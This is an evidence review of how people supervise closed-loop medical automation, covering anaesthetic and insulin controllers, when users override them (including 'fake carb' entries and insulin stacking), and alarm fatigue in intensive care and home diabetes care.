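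The larger trial that followed did not measure attention. *End-Tidal Control Versus Manual Control of Inhalational Anesthesia Delivery* (McCabe, Dear and colleagues, 2024) reports that the anaesthetic gas was within 5% of the anaesthetist's stated target 98% of the time with the loop and 45.7% of the time by hand. The FDA summary includes a second analysis, which inferred the desired level from where the gas settled after each change. By that measure, the loop was on target 91.7% of the time and manual control 80.8%. Anaesthetists working by hand were probably often content with a steady level near their stated target, so how closely the gas follows a target is also a poor measure of how closely anyone is watching.

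Intensive care has a similar gap in the evidence. *Effects of closed loop ventilation on ventilator settings, patient outcomes*, a systematic review of self-adjusting ventilators, found that several needed fewer manual interventions but judged that researchers had not studied staff workload enough. Fewer interventions do not necessarily mean less work. In *Effects of Automated Versus Conventional Ventilation on Quality of Oxygenation*, staff intervened less with an automated ventilator but had to deal with more alarms, which lasted longer.

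### What anaesthetists do with spare attention

Long stretches of an ordinary anaesthetic are quiet even without closed-loop control. In *Effects of Intraoperative Reading on Vigilance and Workload during Anesthesia Care*, Slagle and Weinger (2009) studied 172 operations at two teaching hospitals in San Diego. Trained observers recorded what the anaesthetist or nurse anaesthetist was doing. At random intervals of 7 to 15 minutes, the observer switched on a red light on or beside the monitors and timed how long the clinician took to report it.

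Clinicians read in 60 of the operations (35%), for about half an hour on average. They read only during maintenance, the phase after the patient is safely asleep and before waking begins. Their workload was lower while they were reading. They took just under 30 seconds on average to report the light, and whether or not they were reading made no significant difference.

A follow-up study covered 319 operations at another American hospital, after web browsers had become available on anaesthetic workstations. Clinicians distracted themselves at least once in 54% of cases, most often with personal internet use. These distractions lasted a median of 2.3 seconds before the clinician switched to another task, and they took up about 2% of a typical case. Clinicians were slower to report the light in cases without distractions than in cases with them. Reviewers found three distractions that coincided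 with a departure from expected care and judged that none had caused it.

These results are reassuring about reading, but less so about supervision in general. The clinicians chose to read when little was happening, but a fault in a loop can occur at any moment, including one the anaesthetist has judged to be safe. The red light was also much easier to recognise than most faults, because it was bright, meant only one thing and came on several times in each operation. Clinicians knew to expect it and knew that someone was watching them, although the researchers had not told them that the study concerned reading or distraction.

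### Experiments in the simulator

The closest randomised test of automation and attention in anaesthesia concerns record keeping rather than drug delivery. Anaesthetists traditionally copy the patient's vital signs onto a chart every few minutes, which makes them look at the monitor. *Comparison of the Effects of Automated and Manual Record Keeping* (Tse, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested whether anaesthetists become less attentive when software fills in the chart. Twenty anaesthetists in Hong Kong took over the anaesthetic in a simulated leg amputation for 45 minutes, ten with automatic records and ten with paper. Suction sounds can be a sign of blood loss, so the researchers counted how many of six each person noticed.

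The group with automatic records rated its workload lower, at 34.2 on a 100-point scale compared with 46.7 for the other group. Each group noticed 56.7% of the sounds, but the share varied so much within each group that the true difference between them could be about 30 percentage points in either direction. The study is therefore too small to support Tse and colleagues' conclusion that automation reduces workload without compromising vigilance. They had predicted that it would make people less vigilant. The group with the lower workload did not notice more sounds, which is some evidence against assuming that people use freed attention to watch more closely. The software never failed, so the experiment did not test whether people would catch its mistakes.

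*Clinical triggers and vital signs influencing crisis acknowledgment* describes another simulation, in which some anaesthetists managed a deteriorating patient while others only observed. The two groups acknowledged a crisis at similar thresholds, and many in both waited until the patient was seriously unwell. This suggests that an anaesthetist who is only supervising need not react more slowly than one doing the work, at least when deliberately watching for trouble. The result may not hold for someone supervising a machine that has worked well all morning.

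A supervisor who notices a problem in time may still misread it. In *Anesthesiologists' management of simulated critical incidents*, only 40% of participants correctly diagnosed a severe allergic reaction, and 63% made fixation errors, meaning they held on to a plan when the signs no longer fitted it. Those who gathered more information during the allergic reaction made the correct diagnosis more often. The simulations involved no closed loop, so automation cannot have caused these failures.

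### Why reliable machines are hard to watch

The standard account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Designers automate a task partly because people are unreliable at it, then ask a person to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. But even highly motivated people are bad at monitoring a process in which very little happens, and there is less to see as the automation becomes more successful.

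Psychologists call the decline in attention over a long watch the vigilance decrement. The psychologist Joel Warm told anaesthetists at their 1992 annual meeting that half of the decline occurs within about 15 minutes and all of it within about 30 (Edsall, 1993, *"Vigilance" Discussed by ASA Panel*). He said it is worst when the task is continuous, the signals are rare and irregular, and the watcher cannot influence when the next one comes. An anaesthetist supervising a closed loop through a three-hour operation is in roughly this position, though most have other tasks that break up the watch.

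Warm's other point was that most of the decline is not a loss of perception. People still see the signal but need more convincing before they respond to it. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of deciding whether a signal is present, shows why this may be partly reasonable. Let *p* be the chance that a fault is present at any given check. An ideal observer should act when the reading is more likely under a fault than under normal operation by a factor of at least

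((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed fault).

If faults are present at 1 check in 100, the first term is 99. If a better machine reduces that rate to 1 in 1,000, the term rises to 999, so its supervisor should want about ten times as much evidence before intervening, provided the consequences of intervening or not intervening stay the same. Some of what looks like complacency may be a sensible response to a good machine, but it still means that the supervisor will act later when the machine is wrong.

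The psychologist Raja Parasuraman told the same meeting that complacency grows as a machine becomes more reliable. He, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the classic experiment in 1993. Participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They missed many more of the system's failures when its reliability had stayed constant than when it had varied, and the difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently whether or not the system's reliability varied.

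The experiment supports claims about consistent machines more directly than claims about highly reliable ones. It also suggests that both readings of the French trial could be right, because people became complacent only when they had other work to do, and freed attention is valuable because the anaesthetist can use it for other work. An anaesthetist who turns to bleeding or a difficult airway while the loop gives the drug could deal with that problem better but be slower to notice that the loop had failed.

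Silent failures make this worse. Barshi (2024), a NASA researcher writing for air traffic controllers in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, considers being on the loop harder than being in it or out of it. He imagines supervising a coffee maker overnight, which would require knowing every stage the machine goes through and allow little sleep. Barshi wants machines to show their current state and when they are about to change it, and he asks supervisors to maintain "proper paranoia" about equipment that nearly always works. Designers usually rely on alarms to make up for lapses in attention, but an alarm can only help with faults the system can detect.

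### Is a more reliable machine still safer?

Complacency does not necessarily cancel the benefit of better automation. Suppose a loop develops a dangerous fault in 1 operation in 100 and the anaesthetist misses 10% of these faults. Then 1 operation in 1,000 has a fault that nobody catches. If the manufacturer reduces the fault rate to 1 in 1,000, the anaesthetist could miss every fault and patients would be no worse off. This holds only if the remaining faults are no more harmful than the ones removed, which may be optimistic because engineers tend to fix the common and obvious faults first and leave the strange ones.

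Parasuraman suggested keeping the person involved by giving them some manual tasks or simulated problems at intervals, under safe, controlled conditions. Anaesthesia developers are mostly moving in the other direction. *Prediction of surgery start for automated anesthesia using draping detection* (2025) notes that anaesthetists still have to switch current systems between modes by hand at the beginning and end of a case. It aims to automate these changes, using video to recognise when staff cover the patient with surgical drapes. This would reduce the task-switching that can lead to errors, but it would also remove one of the remaining moments when the anaesthetist has to engage with the controller.

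The medical data do not yet show whether clinicians watch more reliable machines less. The French trial compared a loop with manual control and did not compare loops of differing reliability. The reading studies involved no automatic drug delivery, and the Hong Kong experiment used software that always worked. Together they show that automation can reduce looking and workload, and that clinicians can spend quiet periods on other things without becoming slower to report a bright light. The claim that people watch reliable machines less is plausible for anaesthesia, but it rests on laboratory work with other tasks.

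### The missing experiment

Researchers could test this directly by making a loop fail without warning in a simulator. For example, the BIS sensor could start to read too high, so that the controller gave more and more propofol while the display stayed close to 45. The researchers would measure how long each anaesthetist took to notice, whether they identified the cause, and how much excess drug the simulated patient received before they took over. A comparison group would face the same false readings while dosing by hand. Other groups could use loops that had been more or less reliable beforehand, or have extra tasks to do.

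There appears to be no published experiment of this kind on closed-loop anaesthesia, though one may have been missed. The method is familiar; one simulation team, for instance, tested ten pairs of trainees with crossed oxygen and nitrous oxide supply lines. GE came closer with End-tidal Control. According to Innolitics, GE's studies in pigs covered how usable the system was in various failure modes and when clinicians misused it. The summary gives criteria for how well the system controlled the gas, but no figures for how quickly clinicians recognised a failure.

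The experiment would need more participants than most simulator studies have. To distinguish reliably between a group that catches 90% of faults and one that catches 70%, researchers would need about 60 anaesthetists in each group, compared with ten in the Hong Kong study. They could not test fewer people repeatedly instead, because each participant can be surprised only once. The anaesthetist and simulation researcher David Gaba warned on the 1992 panel that people expect trouble far more in a simulator than at work, so even the first failure would not be a complete surprise.

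## When do supervisors override the controller, and does it help?

Supervisors override closed-loop systems fairly often, but researchers have rarely checked whether the patient did better as a result. The evidence is best for insulin, where accurate information from the user improves control and extra doses sometimes cause low glucose. Anaesthesia trial papers give some counts of overrides and a few reasons for them, but they do not show what would have happened without the overrides.

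### Why the override rate is not enough

A patient needs an override if they will do better with it than if the controller carries on alone. The patient may or may not need an override, and the supervisor may or may not make one, so there are four possible outcomes. The table uses invented numbers for two anaesthetists, A and B, who each supervise a loop on 1,000 occasions, on 40 of which the patient needs an override.

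| | Patient needs an override | Patient does not need one |
|---|---|---|
| **Anaesthetist overrides** | A: 36, B: 4 | A: 14, B: 46 |
| **Anaesthetist does not override** | A: 4, B: 36 | A: 946, B: 914 |

Supervisors A and B each override the controller 50 times, a rate of 5%. A makes 36 of the 40 overrides that patients need and 14 unnecessary ones, while B makes only 4 of the needed overrides and interrupts a well-functioning controller 46 times. If a useful override does ten times as much good as an unnecessary one does harm, A's overrides have a net benefit of 36 × 10 − 14 = 346 units. B's have a net benefit of 4 × 10 − 46 = −6 units, so B's patients would be slightly better off if B never overrode the controller.

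More generally, let *p* be the share of occasions on which the patient needs an override, *h* the share of those on which the supervisor makes one, and *f* the share of the remaining occasions on which the supervisor overrides anyway. The override rate is

*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

A trial that reports only the override rate doesn't show how well the controller or the supervisor performed. A low rate could result from an excellent controller or an inattentive supervisor, and a high rate from a poor controller or a supervisor who intervenes too readily. To distinguish these explanations, investigators would have to estimate what the controller would have done after each override and how the patient would have responded. They would also have to search the periods without overrides for times when the supervisor should have intervened, which is much more work than counting logged overrides.

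### Overrides during surgery

The available counts from operating theatres vary widely, partly because they cover different acts.

| System | What happened | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Early blood-pressure loop, Hong Kong | Monitoring failed and the loop had to stop | 7 of 60 (12%) |
| AsisTIVA, Japan | Patient left the trial during surgery | 1 of 60 (2%) |
| ACTIVA, Italy | No takeover reported | 0 of 139 |
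| Remifentanil loop, Lille | Anaesthetist interrupted the loop to give an extra dose | 9 of 26 (35%) |
| Three loops together, Brussels | Anaesthetist overrode the upper limit for propofol | 9 of 45 (20%) |
| Three loops together, Brussels | Anaesthetist overrode the upper limit for remifentanil | 13 of 45 (29%) |

The anaesthetists in Lille and Brussels were adding a dose or raising a limit, which is a much smaller step than abandoning automatic control for the rest of the operation. Their higher override rates therefore do not mean that they trusted their systems less.

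The Hong Kong loop used a very simple controller, which ran phenylephrine at a fixed rate whenever the mother's systolic pressure was at or below her baseline and stopped it when the pressure rose above. Felippe and colleagues attribute the seven interruptions to monitoring failures, mostly from shivering, which disturbs an arm cuff. These are among the clearest cases of a necessary takeover, because the controller can't tell whether to give the drug without a pressure reading.

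However, the published results probably leave those patients out. Ngan Kee, Tam and colleagues (2007), in *Closed‐loop feedback computer‐controlled infusion of phenylephrine for maintaining blood pressure*, describe 53 patients, seven fewer than 60. They report that 94.6% of pressure readings up to the incision in the womb were within 20% of baseline. If the seven are missing, that figure covers only patients for whom nobody had to intervene.

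The one patient who left the AsisTIVA trial during surgery was almost certainly the one with the swapped pumps, because the main analysis excluded only one person. If the patient left because of the swap, the trial's one known takeover corrected a staff mistake and is not evidence of a software fault. Nagata and colleagues had allowed for 5% of patients switching to manual control, or about three in a group of 60.

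In the same trial, the software's minimum propofol concentration kept one patient too deeply anaesthetised. The anaesthetist could have switched to manual control and given less, but did not. Nagata and colleagues think the minimum did no major harm, and the anaesthetist may have welcomed the extra protection against waking. Experts with a full record of the case could therefore still disagree about whether the patient needed an override.

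*Clinical Performance of a Bispectral Index Controlled Closed-Loop Administration System* (Schiavo, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2024) reports that ACTIVA automatically put all 139 plastic surgery patients to sleep and kept them asleep, with no takeovers. By the rule of three, the true takeover rate in similar patients could still be about 2%. A supervisor may still have had something to correct, because the typical patient spent 16% of the operation with a BIS below 40. Anaesthetists can normally adjust ACTIVA's ratio of remifentanil to propofol during surgery, but the investigators fixed it for this study, which removed one of the main adjustments a supervisor would have.

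That adjustment could be useful because the anaesthetist knows things that no sensor measures. Nagata and colleagues point out that an anaesthetist can learn from the surgeon that a more painful stage is coming and prepare for it. AsisTIVA can respond only once the patient's readings change.

None of these papers gives the average time between a problem and the takeover. According to Felippe and colleagues, studies of blood-pressure loops often describe the burden of overriding and the delay before takeover without measuring them. They also report that a four-drug system for heart surgery needed continuous oversight, but not how often anyone had to intervene. They want future studies to record how often, when and why clinicians override the controller. This would be a considerable improvement, but these records would still miss cases where a patient needed an override and did not get one.

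### When clinicians can refuse the advice

Decision-support software leaves a fuller record of disagreement because the clinician has to accept or decline each suggestion. This keeps a human in the loop, so the results apply only partly to people who supervise a machine that acts by itself.

The largest set of figures comes from a study of software that advises on intravenous fluids during surgery. *Assisted Fluid Management Software Guidance for Intraoperative Fluid Administration* (Maheshwari, Malhotra and Bao, 2021) tested it in 330 patients at nine American hospitals, with funding from the software's manufacturer, Edwards Lifesciences. The software predicts whether a bolus, a quick dose of fluid, will make the heart pump more blood with each beat, and recommends one if so. When it has too little information to predict the response, it proposes a test bolus.

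Clinicians declined 1,209 of the 2,550 suggestions, or 47%. By far the most common reason, at 41%, was that the patient's blood pressure was normal. Only 7% of the reasons were that the patient would not respond to fluid, which is what the software tries to predict. Many clinicians probably saw no need to give fluid to a patient with normal blood pressure, even if the heart would have responded. That explanation fits the reasons better than distrust of the new software, which is what Maheshwari and colleagues presume. Clinicians also declined because they were busy (4% of the reasons) or by mistake (six times).

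The 47% may also overstate how often they disagreed. After a refusal the software stayed silent for only five minutes, so one disagreement could produce several refusals.

Boluses had the desired effect 66% of the time when clinicians followed a recommendation, and 41% of the time when they gave one without a prompt. The 66% covers only occasions when the software and the clinician agreed. Nobody gave the boluses that the software recommended and the clinician refused, so the study cannot show how often those would have worked, or whether the refusals helped or harmed patients. A clinician who is replacing lost blood may also be right to give fluid that does not increase the heart's output.

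Clinicians may follow the advice more as they get used to it. *Behind the learning curve*, a post by researchers who introduced the same software in cancer surgery, covers 404 boluses in 59 patients. In the later of two periods, clinicians gave fewer boluses on their own initiative and more at the software's suggestion, and a larger share of boluses worked. They had probably learned when to rely on the software, because there would be little reason to expect better results if they had just stopped thinking about its suggestions. Other things may also have changed between the periods.

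Whether patients benefit is still unknown. *Investigating the effectiveness of an intraoperative decision support guided fluid therapy intervention* (2025) is the protocol for a trial in which 16 hospitals adopt the software at randomly chosen times. The investigators will compare major complications and deaths within 30 days. The trial will test whether clinicians do better with the software than without it, but not whether they were right to refuse particular suggestions.

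Agreement between software and clinicians is also weak evidence that either is right. *Clinical Evaluation of an AI-Assisted Decision Support System for General Anesthesia Management* (2026) used data from six centres and found that an AI system's propofol decisions matched the anaesthetists' more than 90% of the time. They agreed less about blood pressure, which the system recommended treating more often. The anaesthetists may have been wrong in some of those cases, since other studies have associated low blood pressure during surgery with kidney and heart injury.

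People with diabetes accepted dosing advice far more often than clinicians accepted the fluid suggestions. In *Clinical Evaluation of a Novel CGM-Informed Bolus Calculator*, 25 people used a calculator that suggests insulin doses, and the typical participant took about 90% of doses exactly as recommended. One likely reason is that people open the calculator after deciding to take insulin, whereas the fluid software interrupts clinicians who may not be planning to give fluid.

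Users can also lose trust in a calculator because of their own entry errors, since bad advice looks much the same to them whether the software or the entry was wrong. *Comprehensive Analysis of the Real Lifestyles of T1D Patients* reports that even educated, cooperative patients often entered the wrong amount of carbohydrate and so got the wrong dose. After this happened several times, they stopped trusting the calculator and used it less.

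### Leaving automatic mode

Insulin users take over from the controller by going back to setting doses by hand. Many users of Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first approved hybrid closed-loop system, did so permanently. *Closed-loop systems* (2024) gives discontinuation rates of 33% after 12 months in adults and 30% after six months in children. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (2022) cites a demographically diverse group of adults, 31% of whom never turned on automatic control.

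They quit mostly because of the work and the equipment. The 670G needed frequent finger-prick tests to calibrate its sensor, gave many alarms and, according to *New closed-loop insulin systems*, required a lot of input from the user to stay in automatic mode. Some users were also disappointed with their glucose results. Many of these people probably decided that the system wasn't worth the trouble, so their quitting is weak evidence about whether they could choose better doses than the controller.

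Others kept the system but used it less. In *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes*, children spent 78% of the time in automatic mode after four weeks, 69% after three months and 63% after six. Ten of the 71 children stopped using it. These percentages measure overriding only indirectly, because a pump can also leave automatic mode by itself when it loses the sensor signal.

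People who spend more time in automatic mode tend to have better glucose control, but they probably had better control to begin with. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* notes that people with higher average glucose at the start tended to use the algorithm less. The randomised trials are better evidence, and they suggest that someone who permanently leaves automatic mode loses 10 to 12 percentage points of time in range.

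Users of newer systems seem to stay in automatic mode for most of the day. Atik-Altinok, Mansuroglu and colleagues followed 29 children and young adults in Turkey who used the 670G's successor, the 780G (*Does minimed 780G™ insulin pump system affect energy and nutrient intake?*, 2024). The typical participant was in automatic mode 100% of the time at three months and 98% at six. These figures are close to a best case, because families could reach the diabetes team at any hour and the study included only people who kept to its protocol.

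*A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (2021) gives a better estimate of how many people quit. Loop is open-source software for running an insulin pump. Over six months, 15 users (3%) reported stopping, and another 62 stopped sending data without explanation, so the share who quit was between 3% and 14%. Even 14% is well below the rates for the 670G, though people who choose open-source software are probably unusually committed. Those who continued had the loop running at least 83% of the time.

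### Invented meals

A user who wants more insulin than the controller will give can stay in automatic mode and announce food that they are not going to eat, and the pump will deliver a meal dose. Users call these entries "fake carbs". *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle* quotes a German woman who uses an open-source system and adds fake carbs when changes to her settings have not worked. She says that "the Loop reacts a little more aggressively" when she does this.

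It is hard to tell how common this is. Atik-Altinok and colleagues compared the carbohydrate that participants announced to the pump with what they recorded in three-day food diaries. After three months, participants announced 221 g a day and recorded 185 g, a difference of 20%. After six months, they announced 230 g and recorded 184 g, a difference of 25%. Participants may have invented some of the extra carbohydrate to get more insulin, but people also forget to write food down.

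The period before automatic mode is a doubtful baseline because participants then announced only 119 g of carbohydrate a day, against 187 g in their diaries. The investigators treat these amounts as consistent because the difference was not statistically significant, but the gap is large. Time in range rose slightly over the study, from 79% to 81%, so there is no sign that over-announcing worsened glucose control for the group as a whole.

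Some specialists recommend overstating carbohydrate to get more insulin from the pump. The MiniMed 780G has a safety feature that reduces a meal dose when the pump predicts low glucose. The user cannot turn it off, and in pregnancy it often leaves glucose too high after meals. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy* (2025), an Italian expert statement, suggests announcing 10% to 70% more carbohydrate than the woman plans to eat. For example, if she needs 1 unit of insulin for every 10 g, a 50 g meal calls for 5 units. Announcing 65 g raises the calculated dose to 6.5 units, which leaves room for the pump's reduction.

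The same statement advises against relying on fake carbohydrate entries with Control-IQ, especially in sleep mode. It recommends ordinary correction doses instead, no more than once every two to three hours. Users therefore need to know how their controller works before they copy a workaround from someone with a different pump.

A small experiment with Omnipod's controller gives some idea of the risk. In *Performance of the Omnipod Personalized Model Predictive Control Algorithm*, 12 adults took the normal insulin dose for one breakfast and a dose 30% too large for another. The controller limited the drop in glucose, with average glucose at its lowest point reaching 114 mg/dL after the larger dose and 121 after the normal one. But three of the 12 had to eat extra carbohydrate after the larger dose, and none did after the normal one. Over the four hours after breakfast, participants spent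 about 10 minutes at or above 250 mg/dL with the larger dose and about 30 with the normal one, a difference that could easily be due to chance in so small a group.

Some controllers also keep adjusting insulin for invented meals, and a doctor who later reviews the data will see those meals recorded as real. It would be better to let users ask openly for stronger dosing. *Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm* examines a function of this kind.

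### What the user knows, and what the controller is already doing

The best argument for overriding the controller is that the user often has information it lacks. A user knows when they are about to go for a run, but the controller can respond only after glucose starts to fall. A user who has slept on their sensor may suspect that a low reading is false and check it with a finger-prick test. The Cambridge paper also lists illness, the days before a period and high-fat meals, all of which can raise insulin needs beyond the controller's built-in safety limits. Users then have to add correction doses themselves.

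*The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* reports a trial in adolescents using the 780G. Those who counted carbohydrates spent 80.3% of the time in range, compared with 73.5% for those who chose one of three fixed meal sizes, a difference of about 1.6 hours a day. Both groups used the same pump, so the trial comes close to measuring how much the user's input improves control, at least for announcing meals. Even the rougher announcements were enough for fairly good control.

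*Insulin delivery characteristics and glycemic control in older adults* (2026) found a similar pattern in routine use of the 780G. In the group with better control, doses users gave themselves made up 46% of all insulin, compared with 35% in the other group, and the pump gave fewer automatic corrections. The better-controlled group also spent slightly more time with low glucose, 1.5% compared with 0.8%. The study cannot show that the users' own doses caused either difference. People who reliably take insulin for meals may also manage their diabetes better in other ways.

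The main danger is double dosing, which people with diabetes call insulin stacking. Suppose a user's glucose is 220 mg/dL, the target is 120 and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50, so the user needs two units in total. If the controller has already given one extra unit that has not taken effect yet, one more is enough. But a user who sees only the high reading might announce 20 g of food they have not eaten and get two more units. Together, the three units would lower glucose from 220 to 70 mg/dL, the usual threshold for low glucose. The controller can then do no more than soften the fall by reducing its background insulin.

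When pumps calculate a correction dose, they subtract insulin that is still active to avoid giving too much. They typically do not subtract it from the part of a dose that covers food, so users can bypass the protection by entering a meal they are not eating, or by injecting insulin with a pen and not recording it. Most episodes of severe low blood sugar in the CamAPS FX data appeared to follow users' own excessive doses.

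A high reading alone is a poor reason to add insulin, because the controller is already responding to it. The user has a much stronger reason when they have information the controller lacks, such as an unannounced meal. If glucose stays high for hours despite repeated doses, the infusion set may be blocked. If so, more insulin through the same tube will not help, and the user needs to replace the set and may need an injection.

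### Too little trust and too much

Both distrust and overconfidence can lead to bad overrides. For *A qualitative study of clinician attitudes towards closed‐loop systems*, Farrington, Murphy and Hovorka (2020) interviewed 36 clinicians at English diabetes clinics in 2017 and 2018. Several expected that people who had managed their own glucose closely for years would find it hard to leave this to an algorithm. One nurse thought such people would need a lot of reassurance, because they would have to give up the close attention that had made them good at managing diabetes. These were mostly predictions, since only ten of the 36 had been extensively involved in closed-loop trials.

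Users' own accounts more often describe expecting too much. *Closed-loop systems* reports that some users had expected the algorithm to learn faster and were disappointed. Before starting on the 780G, most of the young people in the Turkish clinic said they would be able to eat as much junk food as they liked without high or low glucose. Their food diaries showed no significant change in diet over the next six months, so they did not act on this belief as much as the investigators had feared.

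Some users seem to contribute less as the controller does more. *Real-world efficacy of MiniMed™780G recommended settings* (2025) followed young people whose clinics switched them to more aggressive settings. Automatic corrections rose from 0.14 to 0.18 units per kilogram a day, while the number of meals users entered fell at first from 4.15 to 3.82 a day. They may have eaten less often or relied more on the pump.

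A dietitian in the English study had seen participants in earlier trials become "a bit more lax" because they expected the loop to deal with whatever they missed. More seriously, an obstetrician worried that some users might take no notice even if the system went completely wrong.

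## Do alarms bring the supervisor back in time?

Designers rely on alarms to bring back a supervisor whose attention has drifted, but alarms do this badly when real problems are rare. Most alarms are then false or need no action, so people learn to respond late or not at all. Alarms can also cause harm. In November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a recall of insulin pumps that detected blockages that did not exist and stopped delivering insulin until the user responded.

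### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a dangerous fault occurs once in every 1,000 hours of use. The alarm detects 95% of these faults, but it also sounds falsely once every 50 hours. Over 1,000 hours there will be, on average, 0.95 real alarms and 20 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

0.95 / (0.95 + 20) ≈ 4.5%,

or about 1 in 22. Someone who wore such a device around the clock would hear a false alarm about every two days and a real one about every six weeks.

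In general, if faults occur *r* times an hour, the alarm detects a share *d* of them, and false alarms sound *f* times an hour, the share of real alarms is

*rd* / (*rd* + *f*).

| Change to the example | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 22 |
| The alarm detects every fault | 1 in 21 |
| False alarms occur half as often | 1 in 12 |
| Faults become ten times rarer | about 1 in 210 |

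Better detection makes almost no difference to how likely an alarm is to be real, because false alarms far outnumber real ones. Making the machine ten times safer makes each alarm nearly ten times less likely to be real. For half the alarms to be real, the device could give only about one false alarm every six weeks. The same arithmetic applies to any warning about a rare event, including the approval prompts in AI tools.

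### Alarms in hospital

The best data on alarms come from intensive care. Drug delivery is only one source of alarms there, but the staff, much like an anaesthetist supervising a loop, are trained and close to the patient. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, stored every monitor alarm from five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes.

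Nurse researchers then checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of heart rhythm disturbance and found that 88.8% were false. Even among the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes fatal rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

The hospital's own settings caused some of the noise. The manufacturer's default alarm for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm, was a silent message, but the hospital had changed it to a beep. Drew and colleagues list patients with persistent atrial fibrillation among the main causes of excessive alarms.

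*Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU* counted one new monitor alarm per bed every 88 seconds, and staff acted on 5% of them. That is about 980 alarms per bed per day, five times the San Francisco figure, but the two teams may have counted different things. The San Francisco monitors produced about 1,250 alarms per bed per day when silent messages were included.

Estimates of how many alarms matter also depend on how "matter" is defined. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which fewer than 23% of intensive care alarms were actionable. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* describes a one-week count of 2,176 alarms in a children's unit. Of these, 68% were false, staff had set off another 26% while handling the patient or equipment, and 5% led to a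 change in treatment.

Klopfenstein and colleagues call an alarm actionable only if staff treat the patient to stop a deterioration. An alarm that leads a nurse to reattach a loose sensor does not count, even though it was useful, because the monitor could not have detected a real problem while the sensor was off. The low percentages therefore measure how often an alarm leads to treatment, and somewhat understate how often one is worth answering.

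Pumps and other treatment machines add to the alarms from monitors. In a Brazilian coronary care unit, Bridi, Louro and da Silva (2014), in *Clinical Alarms in intensive care*, recorded 426 alarms in 40 hours. Monitors produced 227 of these, and infusion pumps, dialysis pumps, ventilators and heart-assist balloons produced the other 199.

*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* reports 6,571 alarms, or 11.7 per patient. Almost three-quarters concerned the equipment, most often a detached heart-monitoring lead or oxygen probe. Staff acknowledged or silenced only 18.8% of the alarms, and many of the others stopped by themselves.

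### How quickly staff respond

Response times are harder to find than alarm counts. In the surgical unit, alarms for low oxygen lasted 27 seconds on average and alarms for low blood pressure lasted 2 minutes 22 seconds. An alarm can end when someone helps the patient, when the patient recovers unaided or when the next reading is normal, so these durations are not response times. The blood pressure figure came from arm cuffs, which take readings minutes apart, so it may depend more on the interval between readings than on the staff.

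A better figure for anaesthesia comes from the San Diego reading study, in which clinicians took just under 30 seconds on average to report a red light. But that light always required a response, and most alarms do not.

Surveys suggest that false alarms change how staff behave. In *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units*, 28 of 33 nurses and 41 of 59 nursing technicians in São Paulo said that frequent false alarms reduced attention or response. Of the 92 respondents, 17 had seen a patient have an alarm-related adverse event.

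*Attitude of resident doctors towards intensive care units' alarm settings* reports a survey of 80 trainee anaesthetists about what they did when an alarm sounded. They first silenced it temporarily and looked for a cause, which is reasonable because it is easier to think without the noise. But 55% of the junior trainees and 66% of the senior ones also widened the alarm limits to stop it. Wider limits may suit a patient whose normal blood pressure is unusual, but if other patients get worse, the alarm will sound later or not at all.

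Alarm fatigue, a slow or absent response to alarms after many that needed no action, can be fatal. Drew and colleagues describe a widely reported death at an American hospital, where several low heart rate alarms sounded before a patient's heart stopped. None of the staff on duty remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

Responding to alarms takes 35% of an intensive care nurse's working time, according to *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*. Automation that frees clinicians from adjusting doses may therefore leave them with little extra attention for the patient if it also produces more alarms, as one automated ventilator did.

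### Alarms at home and at night

People who use automated insulin delivery hear more alarms than people who do more of the work themselves. Everett, Shaw and colleagues (2026) surveyed 838 adults with type 1 diabetes in Los Angeles for *The Emotional Burden and Behavioral Impacts of Alarms and Alerts*.

| | Sensor only | Sensor and pump, mostly manual | Automated delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms several times a day | 32% | 35% | 49% |
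| Often or always ignore alarms | 20% | 27% | 36% |
| Often or always find alarms helpful | 54% | 58% | 60% |

An automated system can produce more alarms, since the sensor, pump and controller can each raise one. But the survey can't show that automation made people ignore alarms, because only 18% of those invited responded, and people with a lot of alarms may have been more willing to take part.

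Ignoring an alarm may also be the right decision. The user may do best to wait if glucose is high and the controller is already giving extra insulin, but waiting is dangerous if the pump has stopped. Everett and colleagues asked about alarms and alerts in general, so the 36% covers both situations.

About a third of users of automated insulin delivery said they often or always overcorrected low glucose after an alert, for example by eating when they could have adjusted their insulin. The controller may already have cut the insulin by then, so the food can push glucose too high. The alarm does bring these supervisors back, but they then override the controller in an unhelpful way.

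Alarms are hardest to respond to at night, because they have to wake someone who may then have to get up, check a child and decide what to do. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit*, a review covering children and adolescents, cites a study of parents and carers of children with glucose sensors. About 70% rated their sleep as fairly bad or very bad, and 30% worried about setting the night alarm limits wrongly. Alarms may not be the only cause of the poor sleep, since fear of low glucose also keeps parents awake. According to the review, it is reasonable to expect people to be less willing to respond at night.

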